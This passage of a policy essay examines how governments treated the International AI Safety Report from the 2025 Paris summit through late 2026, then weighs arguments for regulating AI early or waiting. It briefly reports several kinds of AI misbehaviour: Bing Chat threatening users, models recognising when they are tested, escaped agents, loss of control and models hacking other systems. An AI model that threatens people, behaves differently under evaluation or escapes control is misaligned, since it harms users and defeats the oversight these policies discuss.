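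The remark also covers only a small part of the report. Someone who considers extinction a fantasy still has to deal with the chapters on scams, cyberattacks and bias. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found discussion of current harms "notably muted". Claire Fernandez of EDRi, a digital rights organisation, overstated the point when she said that the summit "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment, since its declaration dealt with both jobs and the environment. But her criticism does suggest that the organisers were not simply favouring present harms over speculative ones.

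Fernandez was speaking to the regulatory news service MLex, whose article *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) also quotes US Vice President JD Vance. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vance told the summit, adding that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity". This is close to a pure case of setting expert assessments aside, because Vance changed the subject without saying that the experts had overestimated the risks or used poor methods.

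Hersey writes that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and now an academic at Tsinghua University, "disparaged" the report at a Tony Blair Institute event in Paris on 9 February. Fu told Bengio that it was "very, very long" and that she had managed only the first 100 pages of the 400-page Chinese translation. Her quoted words are about the report's length and dispute none of its findings. They also don't indicate the position of Beijing, which signed the summit's declaration two days later.

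### From monitoring to noting

The declaration is the best documentary evidence of how the summit treated earlier safety promises. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had pressed companies to make voluntary commitments. An early draft seen by MLex included a promise of "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on them. The final text reads, "We note the voluntary commitments launched there." It also dropped any mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models.

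Monitoring would have given governments a reason to check whether companies were keeping their word, though it would not have forced companies to do anything. A year later, the 2026 edition still found few outside assessments of compliance. The 2025 edition does not recommend monitoring, so deleting the clause didn't contradict it, but the deletion removed a possible source of the evidence that the 2026 edition lacked.

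American pressure may explain the change. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that Washington had insisted on a text with no reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Transformer had leaked a draft the week before that was identical to the final text, so the promise of monitoring had probably been dropped before Vance gave his speech. That timing is consistent with earlier American pressure, but not with the speech itself having caused the change.

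France also did not meet all the conditions that *The Times* described. The declaration is titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and its signatories agreed to step up work on AI's environmental impact. If France was willing to resist Washington on the environment, it could presumably have resisted on monitoring too. No published account explains who asked for the deletion.

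The Paris declaration still mentioned safety. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, quotes its call for AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". Almost any government could accept that goal, and nobody can check whether a signatory has met it.

### The French case for a wider agenda

The French government had good reasons to hold a different kind of summit. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries, mostly those with more advanced AI, while France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. A minister from a country with no frontier developer can do little about how OpenAI tests its models, but she can influence whether her country's schools have access to AI, how it affects employment and where the electricity will come from.

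The wider agenda also attracted more signatures. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the Paris declaration, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. A government worried about global risks might reasonably prefer a vague text signed by China and India to a precise one signed by a few Western allies.

In his closing address, President Emmanuel Macron favoured cutting red tape but also said that regulation was necessary for people to trust AI and not reject it as unreliable. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said. On this view, safety helps adoption. His minister Clara Chappaz had made roughly the same point in her foreword to the report.

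The report does not cover AI's benefits, so it could not have supplied everything such a summit needed. But besides cyberattacks, the 2025 edition discusses several of France's themes, including jobs and environmental damage, so France could have widened the agenda and still put Bengio on the main stage. A wider agenda is a good reason to give the report less time, but it doesn't explain why a document that governments had commissioned for these summits ended up among 100 side events.

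The agenda also produced few results for its breadth. CSIS lists a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, further work on the environment without substantial commitments, and a network of observatories to study job markets. France did better at attracting capital, with Macron announcing €109 billion of investment in French AI.

### Why Washington and London did not sign

The United States and Britain gave nearly opposite reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration, though their refusals looked like a joint stand.

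Vance said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and he complained that European rules on privacy and online content imposed unacceptable costs on small companies. He also wanted AI to stay free from "ideological bias" and warned against becoming dependent on cheap technology from authoritarian states. According to CSIS, Washington reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

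A British spokesperson said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". So Britain officially wanted more on global governance, while the United States wanted less. The national security questions probably included some the experts had reviewed, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Peter Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

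Governments don't always give their real reasons, and Hallam found the British less forthcoming than Vance. The British government may also have wanted to avoid standing apart from a new American administration. But both governments refused a declaration that diplomats had written, not the International AI Safety Report, and neither cited the report as a reason. The British explanation would also be strange coming from a government that thought the experts alarmist.

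### Washington after Paris

Over the following year the Trump administration turned down several more international efforts on AI. Its objections fell mostly on the forums:

| Date | What Washington did | What it objected to | Its comment on the risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Refused to sign the Paris declaration | Regulation and, reportedly, the text's other themes | Vance had not come to discuss safety |
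| September 2025 | Spoke against global governance at the UN Security Council | The forum | Existential risk is an "ideological fixation" |
| February 2026 | Declined to endorse the second International AI Safety Report | Unknown | None |
| February 2026 | Voted against the UN scientific panel | The forum | None on findings, as the panel had published none |
| February 2026 | Rejected global governance at the New Delhi summit | The forum and the policy | Some risks are "speculative" |

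When the second full edition of the report came out on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. This is the least understood of these decisions. The Commerce Department, which appeared in the 2025 edition, didn't respond to a reporter's request for comment.

Washington may have disliked the report's contents, or it may have been withdrawing from international arrangements in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The second explanation fits the administration's other actions better, but it's still a guess. Washington has never said that it disagreed with the experts' findings, so a campaigner who writes that the United States rejected them is presenting a guess as fact.

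The missing signature also matters less than it might seem. The official launch release describes the report as "backed by" an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, but that panel gave only technical feedback, and American officials gave feedback too. The United States withheld its name, which has diplomatic value but gives readers no information about whether the findings are right. Bengio, the report's chair, thought wider consensus would be better, but the report came out without American support.

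### The vote of 117 to 2

Desmarais reports in *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* that the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the new scientific panel. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and America's European allies all voted in favour.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN was going well beyond its mandate and expertise by setting up the panel. How countries govern AI, she argued, was "not a matter for the UN to dictate". She asked the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead. She didn't claim to be rejecting the panel's findings, and the United States couldn't have been, because the panel would not publish its first report until July.

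Lovelace's argument has some force, even though the panel is not allowed to recommend policy and so can't dictate anything. In CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, Laura Caroli and Matt Mande trace the panel to a 2024 proposal by a UN advisory body. The same proposal included a regular policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI. A government that opposes such a framework has some reason to oppose the panel that will supply evidence for it.

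The American objection was fairly new, though. The United States had not forced a vote in August 2025, when the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus. Earlier administrations had cooperated much more. During Trump's first term, Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden, it backed the Bletchley declaration and led a UN resolution on AI. CSIS dates the sharper break to September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" at the Security Council.

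Two American academics, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, joined the panel regardless. They serve in a personal capacity and don't speak for the US government, but their membership means the administration can't claim that the panel excludes American expertise.

### The case for sovereignty and competition

Kratsios set out the administration's case in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, at the summit for which the experts had prepared the second full edition of their report. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He and other officials have explained the administration's reasons on several occasions.

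Some of Washington's objections concern sovereignty. The argument is that AI may determine which countries are rich and which can defend themselves, so voters should be able to remove the people who make its rules, which they can't do with a UN body. Governments that censor their own citizens can also influence such a body, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns of growing Chinese Communist Party influence in international forums. Kratsios added that powers created "in the name of safety" could help governments exert "tyrannical control". Critics of the administration may also find this worry reasonable.

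The other reasons concern competition. Kratsios argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents", presumably because large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. He also said that it "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The administration instead wants to export American AI and American standards, so that other countries adopt them by choice.

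The claim about developing countries has some support. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments want the technology, as Kratsios says. But 117 of them had also voted for the panel, which suggests that many see no conflict between getting AI and having an international body review its risks.

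The sovereignty argument also has a weakness, because a country that buys a complete American system, with its standards and governance model, will live under rules its own voters didn't write. The administration could answer that the country is free to buy something else, which is true, but the choice may be narrow. The UN panel reports that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has another 15%.

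An official could accept every finding in the International AI Safety Report and still think that the UN is the wrong place to discuss them. But Kratsios also called some of the risks "speculative". The word is defensible for human extinction and arguable for loss of control, but it doesn't fit cyberattacks. Seventeen days before his speech, the experts had reported that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in their operations. In AFP's account, Kratsios neither cites nor disputes this finding, so on this point he set aside evidence as well as rejecting the UN as a forum.

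### International texts that Washington does sign

In June 2026 the United States and 34 other nations signed a joint statement on AI at a meeting on supply chains in Washington. The signatories want an approach to AI that "promotes entrepreneurship and innovation for our mutual prosperity", according to the version of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The US administration is evidently willing to sign international statements on AI if they favour adoption and it has helped to set the terms.

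The United States has not boycotted the UN's meetings completely either. It stayed away when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, and Kratsios later accused the dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". But it sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the dialogue's first session, in Geneva the following July. According to Tanner and colleagues, she emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The UN panel presented its report at the same session.

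At home, the administration had by then begun to treat advanced AI as a security problem. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order makes participation voluntary and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the president was reacting to the models' cybersecurity risks. In May the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

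In February the administration declined to endorse a report on AI risks, but by the spring it was arranging to examine some of those risks itself. This is awkward both for critics who read the missing endorsement as indifference to safety and for anyone who quotes Kratsios as proof that Washington considers the risks imaginary.

### September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face that July made the subject much harder to avoid. At the end of September, the White House announced two new arrangements within a week.

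The first was with China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) reproduces the relevant passages from both governments' announcements, which are almost identical. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called it AI and promised the exchange "in November". Neither passage cites an expert assessment.

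The second arrangement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. It fits on one page. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists what the companies promised:

- internal controls on their models during training and deployment, including measures to stop models from hacking other systems;
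- an internal team to check that the controls work;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee both.

The companies face no legal penalty for breaking these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The signatories said only that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time".

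Neither law firm mentions an expert assessment in its summary of the accord. The firms might have left out a passing reference, but the accord is only one page long and has little room for a review of evidence. Its defenders don't seem to have supplied such a review either. Trump's published remarks are about morality and self-policing.

The experts had found no standardised external audits of companies' safety frameworks, a problem the external auditor would address. The drafters could have got the idea from the report or from someone who had read it, but there were more direct possible sources. Illinois had passed a law requiring safety audits, Crowell & Moring note, and members of Congress were considering a bill with similar provisions. Some AI executives had also been raising the same concerns for weeks. The resemblance is too general to show who influenced whom.

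American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May, having held none since 2024, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. The UN panel's report can't have prompted the resumption, because it appeared in July. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report was already available, but no official has credited it with restarting the talks.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and wanting to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims and adds his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences.

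None of the quoted remarks refers to an assessment, although testing models before release is a central subject of the 2026 edition. Bessent could have said that tests had become less reliable because models often recognise when they are being tested. That would have been a good reason for the two largest AI powers to compare methods. He may have thought it unwise to quote a report that his own government had refused to endorse nine months earlier, or his speechwriters may not have thought to cite it.

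Talking to China directly is consistent with what Kratsios and Lovelace had argued, because it keeps the UN out and leaves each government free to refuse any rule. It may also be a quicker way to reduce some risks, since the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel's own figures. But it excludes other countries, whose hospitals and banks an escaped agent could also damage.

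The accord is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's earlier argument that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents. In it, the White House agreed safety commitments with six very large companies, which will "meet regularly to establish standards". Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. He was talking about new regulation, but standards that the largest companies write together could also protect them from smaller competitors.

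In September, the administration abandoned its position that these risks were too speculative to deserve an international conversation, but it kept its objection to global regulation. Yonhap's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes Trump as saying at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which governments had to manage carefully. In the same speech, he promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation".

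Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same day. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a broader account, in which Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The UN panel could not have provided evidence for the agreement on military decisions, because governments had excluded military uses from its mandate.

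### The assessments Washington prefers

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. The report is therefore due around 1 February 2027, about a year after the second International AI Safety Report.

Officials will write it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Ferguson and officials responsible for military technology and federal personnel. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies. He did not list scientists, although the companies and public interest groups may well send some.

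The group may have a tactical use in Weiss's sense, since an administration under pressure to legislate can now point to a study in progress. But it also has practical work to do. According to Baker Botts, its task includes examining whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account, a legal question that neither international panel set out to answer.

The IANS article, which summarises a report by India Narrative, contains the sharper criticism that the government will have to depend on assurances from the companies that build advanced models until it can assess those models independently. This somewhat understates what Washington already has, since the testing centre has agreements with five developers. Endorsing the International AI Safety Report wouldn't have solved the problem either, because its panel runs no tests and takes some of its evidence from companies. Officials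 could have used the report as an independent reading of that evidence whether or not their government endorsed it.

By December the administration was still citing its own judgement. On 3 December, members of its AI task force met the accord's signatories and set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees would aim to meet by that date to review compliance.

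The same White House statement does cite an assessment. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes officials and companies as having "reiterated the government's assessment" of what recent discoveries by AI companies mean for cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages. The assessment was that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may be correct, but the news reports give only the conclusion, so readers can't compare it with the evidence as they could when Burnham published his institute's letter.

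## Whether uncertainty is a reason to act or to wait

Suppose the White House had published the evidence behind its December statement on cryptography, and everyone had found it convincing. Some readers would still want banks to start replacing their encryption at once, because the work takes years and another discovery might leave no time for it. Others would want banks to wait, because a bank that replaces its encryption now might have to do it again when better methods arrive. They would disagree about whether it is worse to act too late or too early.

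The camps in the wider argument about AI often disagree in the same way. The experts who describe the evidence dilemma don't weigh the drawbacks of acting early against those of waiting, so each camp decides for itself how much each matters, usually without saying so.

### The case for waiting

*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* makes one of the more careful arguments for waiting. The International Center for Law & Economics, a nonprofit American research organisation, wrote it in response to a September 2025 White House request for examples of federal rules that hold back AI. The centre recommends "strategic forbearance", under which the government would keep enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety but delay AI-specific rules while it gathers evidence. None of the document's 59 footnotes cites the International AI Safety Report.

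The argument for waiting rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A government that waits can still regulate next year with better information, whereas the effects of regulating today may be hard to undo because companies will have built their products around the rule.

The centre's example of a badly fitting rule is the US approval process for medical devices. Regulators designed it for devices such as pacemakers, whose design stays fixed, so a significant change requires a new submission. Software that looks for tumours in scans can improve as it processes more of them, but under those rules the manufacturer might have to keep selling the first, less accurate version. In December 2024 the regulator finalised guidance that lets manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, so this mistake was at least partly reversible.

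The centre cites a 2004 US law on commercial space travel as a precedent. By its account, the law barred federal safety rules for the spacecraft until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still had to warn passengers of the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain consent. The aviation regulator licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards for the general public. The centre says this wasn't "doing nothing", which seems fair.

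However, the precedent supports a narrower conclusion than the centre draws. Space passengers accepted the risk, but federal standards still protected people on the ground, who had not. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack is more like someone on the ground.

The space law also relied on licensing and disclosure. The centre wants Congress to stop states from regulating how companies design, train and test AI models. It writes that safety protocols, disclosures and audits "have little correlation to safety", but cites no study for that claim. In earlier comments it had accepted minimum federal standards for transparency, a position more consistent with the space law it uses as a precedent.

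Option value can also favour regulation. To explain the concept, the centre cites *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), in which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher consider development that permanently destroys a natural area. If people may later learn that the area was worth more than they thought, they have a reason to leave it alone for now. According to the abstract, an efficient policy in such cases "will generally involve some restriction of the activity". The centre instead treats regulation as the irreversible step and doesn't mention the paper's conclusion.

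The reversal is legitimate in principle. The OECD explains that both benefits and policy costs can be irreversible, and that the calculation also requires a chance to learn something in the meantime. But readers could not tell from the centre's footnote that its main authority on waiting had argued for restraint by developers.

Whether to act or wait therefore depends largely on whether a rule or a harm is harder to undo. Legislatures can repeal a statute, but Thierer, whom the centre also cites, argues that rigid telecommunications rules in the 1980s and 1990s delayed mobile phones and digital networks. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

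### The case for acting early

Casper and colleagues doubt that waiting will produce the evidence governments need. Companies hold much of that evidence and choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions that had led to it.

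Companies may also avoid recording evidence of dangers if they have no duty to do so. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who report a possible design fault by email, because an opposing lawyer could later show the email to a jury.

Even honest researchers find some harms easier to measure than others. They can readily check whether a language model insults an ethnic group, but it's harder to detect a model that has learned to avoid insults and still associates the group with less flattering ideas. A good safety record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to the neglect of warnings about the tenth launch.

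All of this challenges the centre's argument on its own terms, since waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything. It's less persuasive as a reason to think the risks are larger than they look. Casper and colleagues emphasise that industry money and researchers' enthusiasm for technology can make AI seem safer than it is, but they don't discuss the opposite bias, which might affect a researcher whose grants depend on AI seeming dangerous.

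### The tobacco analogy

Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding quotations with the subject removed and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress criticised California's SB 1047 for its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

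Whether a demand for more evidence is reasonable depends on the case. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking caused lung cancer, and tobacco companies were concealing further evidence. S. J. Green, who led research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) notes that the company was hiding evidence of smoking's dangers while Green worked there. Green could judge the company's motives because he knew about that evidence.

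Nobody has shown that AI companies have secret proof that their models will cause a catastrophe. For loss of control, such proof may not exist, because the dispute is mostly about future systems. Lofgren could therefore ask for more evidence without asking anyone to ignore existing evidence.

Hiscott accepts another difference, that some AI leaders publicise the dangers of their own technology. Like Kayser-Bril, she mentions the cynical explanation that they want regulators to depend on them, which may be partly right. But exaggerating a risk to gain influence is quite different from hiding one to sell cigarettes, and the remedies differ too.

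The historical examples have a selection problem too. Casper and colleagues mention tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change, all of which turned out to be real dangers. Historians have less reason to write about cases in which people feared a new technology, governments waited, and nothing much happened, but one would also need those cases to find out how often calls for evidence are a delaying tactic.

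The tobacco analogy works best as an argument for disclosure. Tobacco companies could mislead the public for so long because they knew things that regulators didn't. The Bing Chat case suggests that AI companies, too, sometimes know more than they publish. A legislature can require them to share what they know without assuming that the information will be alarming.

### Rules that produce evidence

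Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with process regulation. Process rules govern how developers work, while substantive rules limit what they may do with their AI systems. In food law, requiring nutrition labels is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is also a good reason to adopt process rules now, because these add to what people know and usually cost much less.

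They propose 15 goals of this kind:

- The government sets up an institute to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register their most advanced models and describe each model's basic features, security, use of computing power and shutdown procedures.
- Developers assess the risks, have outsiders assess them too, plan how to reduce them, and monitor what happens after release.
- Regulators receive all these documents in full, and the public receives redacted versions.
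- Courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

Casper and colleagues also compared seven jurisdictions as they stood in February 2025. Adding up their entries gives these totals:

| Jurisdiction | Goals met | Partly met | Only proposed, in full or in part | Not met |
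|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Britain, Canada and the United States each met only one goal, creating a government institute. No jurisdiction gave courts the power to compare developers' documents. The totals are rough because they count a registration form and an independent risk assessment equally and leave out everything governments have done since.

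The International Center for Law & Economics, like Thierer, objects to the cost, arguing that paperwork burdens small firms most. Casper and colleagues answer that governments can limit the duties to models that exceed a threshold of cost or computing power. They call the danger of a little unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", which is plausible for registration but less so for an outside assessment of every frontier model. The assessors would also have to rely on tests that some models can recognise, so a government might pay for a lot of evidence and learn little from it.

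Another objection is that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers concluded from the reports that stricter rules were necessary. Anyone who wants policy to follow evidence should find this reply hard to reject.

Some of the academics who had called for evidence-based policy ended up fairly close to this position. In 2024, seventeen of them argued that "highly committal" measures should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called their proposed milestones "unworkably vague" and complained that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. In July 2025, the same seventeen, joined by three people who had worked on the California report, published a more specific proposal that disclosed several of the ties.

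The group takes a middle position, that evidence should guide policy and policy should help produce evidence faster. They report both sides of the evidence dilemma and conclude that governments should not stay idle. They would require major AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, and track harm afterwards. They also want legal protection for outside researchers, who often have to bypass a model's safeguards in their tests and can lose their accounts for doing so.

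They also recommend agreeing in advance on what governments will do if particular evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arise can still agree on the response. Transformer had argued for such preparation on practical grounds, since a law that takes 24 months may come too late if legislators start work only after a model shows a dangerous capability. Its writer would require companies to make and keep "if-then commitments" now, but would not write particular thresholds into law until people understood the risks better.

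### A worked example

Whether to act or wait can depend on timing even when everyone agrees on the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that an AI system poses a real danger, and the resulting harm would cost society 100 units. A safeguard that costs 2 units would prevent the harm completely. A government that acts now pays the 2 units whether or not the danger is real.

A government that waits will learn the truth. There is a 95% chance that the danger isn't real, in which case the government pays nothing. If the danger is real, the government can still buy the safeguard with probability q. Otherwise it is too late, and society loses 100. The expected loss from waiting, meaning the average over many such cases, is:

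0.05 × (2q + 100(1 − q))

If there is a 90% chance that prevention will still be possible, q is 0.9 and the expected loss is 0.59. That is less than 2, so the government should wait. If q is 0.5, the expected loss is 2.55, so the government should act. The two choices are equally good when q is about 0.61.

Changing one number at a time shows how far that switching point can move:

| Assumption changed | Waiting is better if q is above |
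|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| The safeguard costs 4 | 0.21 |
| The harm costs 200 | 0.81 |
| The danger has a 20% chance of being real | 0.92 |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | Waiting is always better |

Two legislators could both accept the 5% estimate and agree that q is 0.5, but disagree about the cost of the safeguard. If the first puts it at 2 and the second puts it at 4 because he gives more weight to lost innovation, the first should act and the second should wait. Another expert report on the probability of harm would not settle their disagreement.

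The same numbers show why rules that produce evidence appeal to people in the middle. Suppose a reporting duty adds 0.2 units of loss but gives enough warning to raise q from 0.5 to 0.9. The total expected loss is then 0.79, which is lower than the loss from acting at once or just waiting. If the reports are useless, q stays at 0.5 and the duty adds 0.2 units of loss with no benefit.

The example assumes that waiting resolves the uncertainty, but a government might wait a year and be just as unsure, with less time left to act. It also assumes that the safeguard works. If the safeguard prevents only half of the harm, the expected loss at q = 0.5 is 4.5 for acting now and 3.8 for waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice. This is one way the 2026 edition's warning about ineffective interventions could matter.

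Being able to reverse a safeguard strengthens the case for acting now. If the government can recover half the cost of the safeguard when the danger proves unreal, the average cost of acting now falls to 1.05, and waiting is better only if q is above 0.81. A law that expires unless legislators renew it might have some of this advantage. The International Center for Law & Economics recommends such expiry dates for new AI rules, although it doesn't use them to argue for regulating sooner.

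The calculation also treats a 5% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 5, but many people would pay more than 5 to avoid that chance if the loss were a disaster from which society couldn't recover. The calculation ignores who pays and who gets hurt. It also takes the 5% as given, though experts haven't agreed on a probability for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the probability of such risks "is not meaningful" without past data. If they are right, nobody can do this calculation for the largest risks, and governments will have to decide whether to act or wait without it.

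### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Measuring a new model's marginal risk requires a judgment about what to compare it with. Suppose that out of 10,000 amateurs who try to make a dangerous pathogen, 10 would succeed with textbooks alone, 14 with a search engine, 20 with last year's AI models, and 21 with the new model. The new model adds 1 success compared with last year's models, 7 compared with a search engine, and 11 compared with textbooks. All three figures are correct, but the developer will probably cite the increase of 1 and a campaigner the increase of 11.

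Using last year's models as the baseline means accepting whatever risk they added, so the small increases described in the 2026 edition can build up. The 2025 proposal compares AI with existing technologies such as search engines, which would count those increases. But even that comparison accepts 14 successes as a starting point. To address this, the proposal recommends strengthening defences that work whether or not the attacker uses AI, for instance by involving the companies that sell biological materials. Such measures could reduce every number in the example.

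The choice of baseline can also determine who has to prove their case. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand "the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Under his rule, the law stays as it is and models stay on sale until governments understand those risks. A regulator could equally require developers to understand a model's marginal risk before releasing it, which would keep the model off the market while that risk is unknown.

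Casado has a reasonable argument for his version, since someone who wants to restrict other people should normally explain why. But Casper and colleagues point out that forecasts of future marginal risk will always be somewhat speculative. If legislators have to understand the marginal risk of models that don't exist yet, they may never be able to act in advance.

### Whether more research would settle the dispute

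Better evidence may not bring the camps together. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued that research often drives opposing sides further apart. He thought nature was so complicated that competent scientists would produce enough facts to support several conflicting positions. He called this an "excess of objectivity".

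Sarewitz also thought that scientists' disciplines could influence which risks seemed important to them. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread to native varieties in Mexico. Scientists who engineered plants attacked the methods, and one called the paper worthless. An ecologist who studied how genes spread in the wild accepted some of the criticism but thought the first half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz saw this as a conflict between people who wanted to control individual organisms and people who worried about whole ecosystems, a difference in priorities that more data on maize genes would not have removed.

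His best example concerns Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. For over a decade, studies suggested that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water a year moved through the rock, a rate low enough to meet safety standards. Critics then pushed the Department of Energy to dig a tunnel and sample the rock. The samples suggested much faster movement, and outside experts widened the range to between 1 and 30 millimetres. Later attempts to repeat the analysis gave inconsistent results. After 20 years of research the uncertainty had grown, but President Bush approved the next step in 2002.

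Sarewitz concluded that politicians should settle disputes over values before asking scientists for help. For deadlocked controversies, he suggested a "quiet period" in which anyone who made a scientific claim in public debate would also have to state their values and interests. In the AI debate, a campaigner who quoted the International AI Safety Report would have to say how much economic growth she would give up for safety, and a trade association would have to say how much risk it would accept for growth. Readers would probably learn more from these statements than from another quotation.

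Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, welcomed Sarewitz's criticism but disagreed with his remedy. They argued that if values already influence scientific work, politicians can't settle questions of value first and then ask scientists for neutral facts. They wanted scientists to examine their own assumptions in public instead. Their objection to his remedy seems right, though it doesn't affect his explanation of why the disputes last so long.

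Yucca Mountain can also be read as evidence that research is useful even when it doesn't produce agreement. The early estimates were precise but may well have been wrong, and the new studies gave people good reason to doubt them. An official is better off knowing that she is unsure than being confidently mistaken, even if the debate becomes more contentious.

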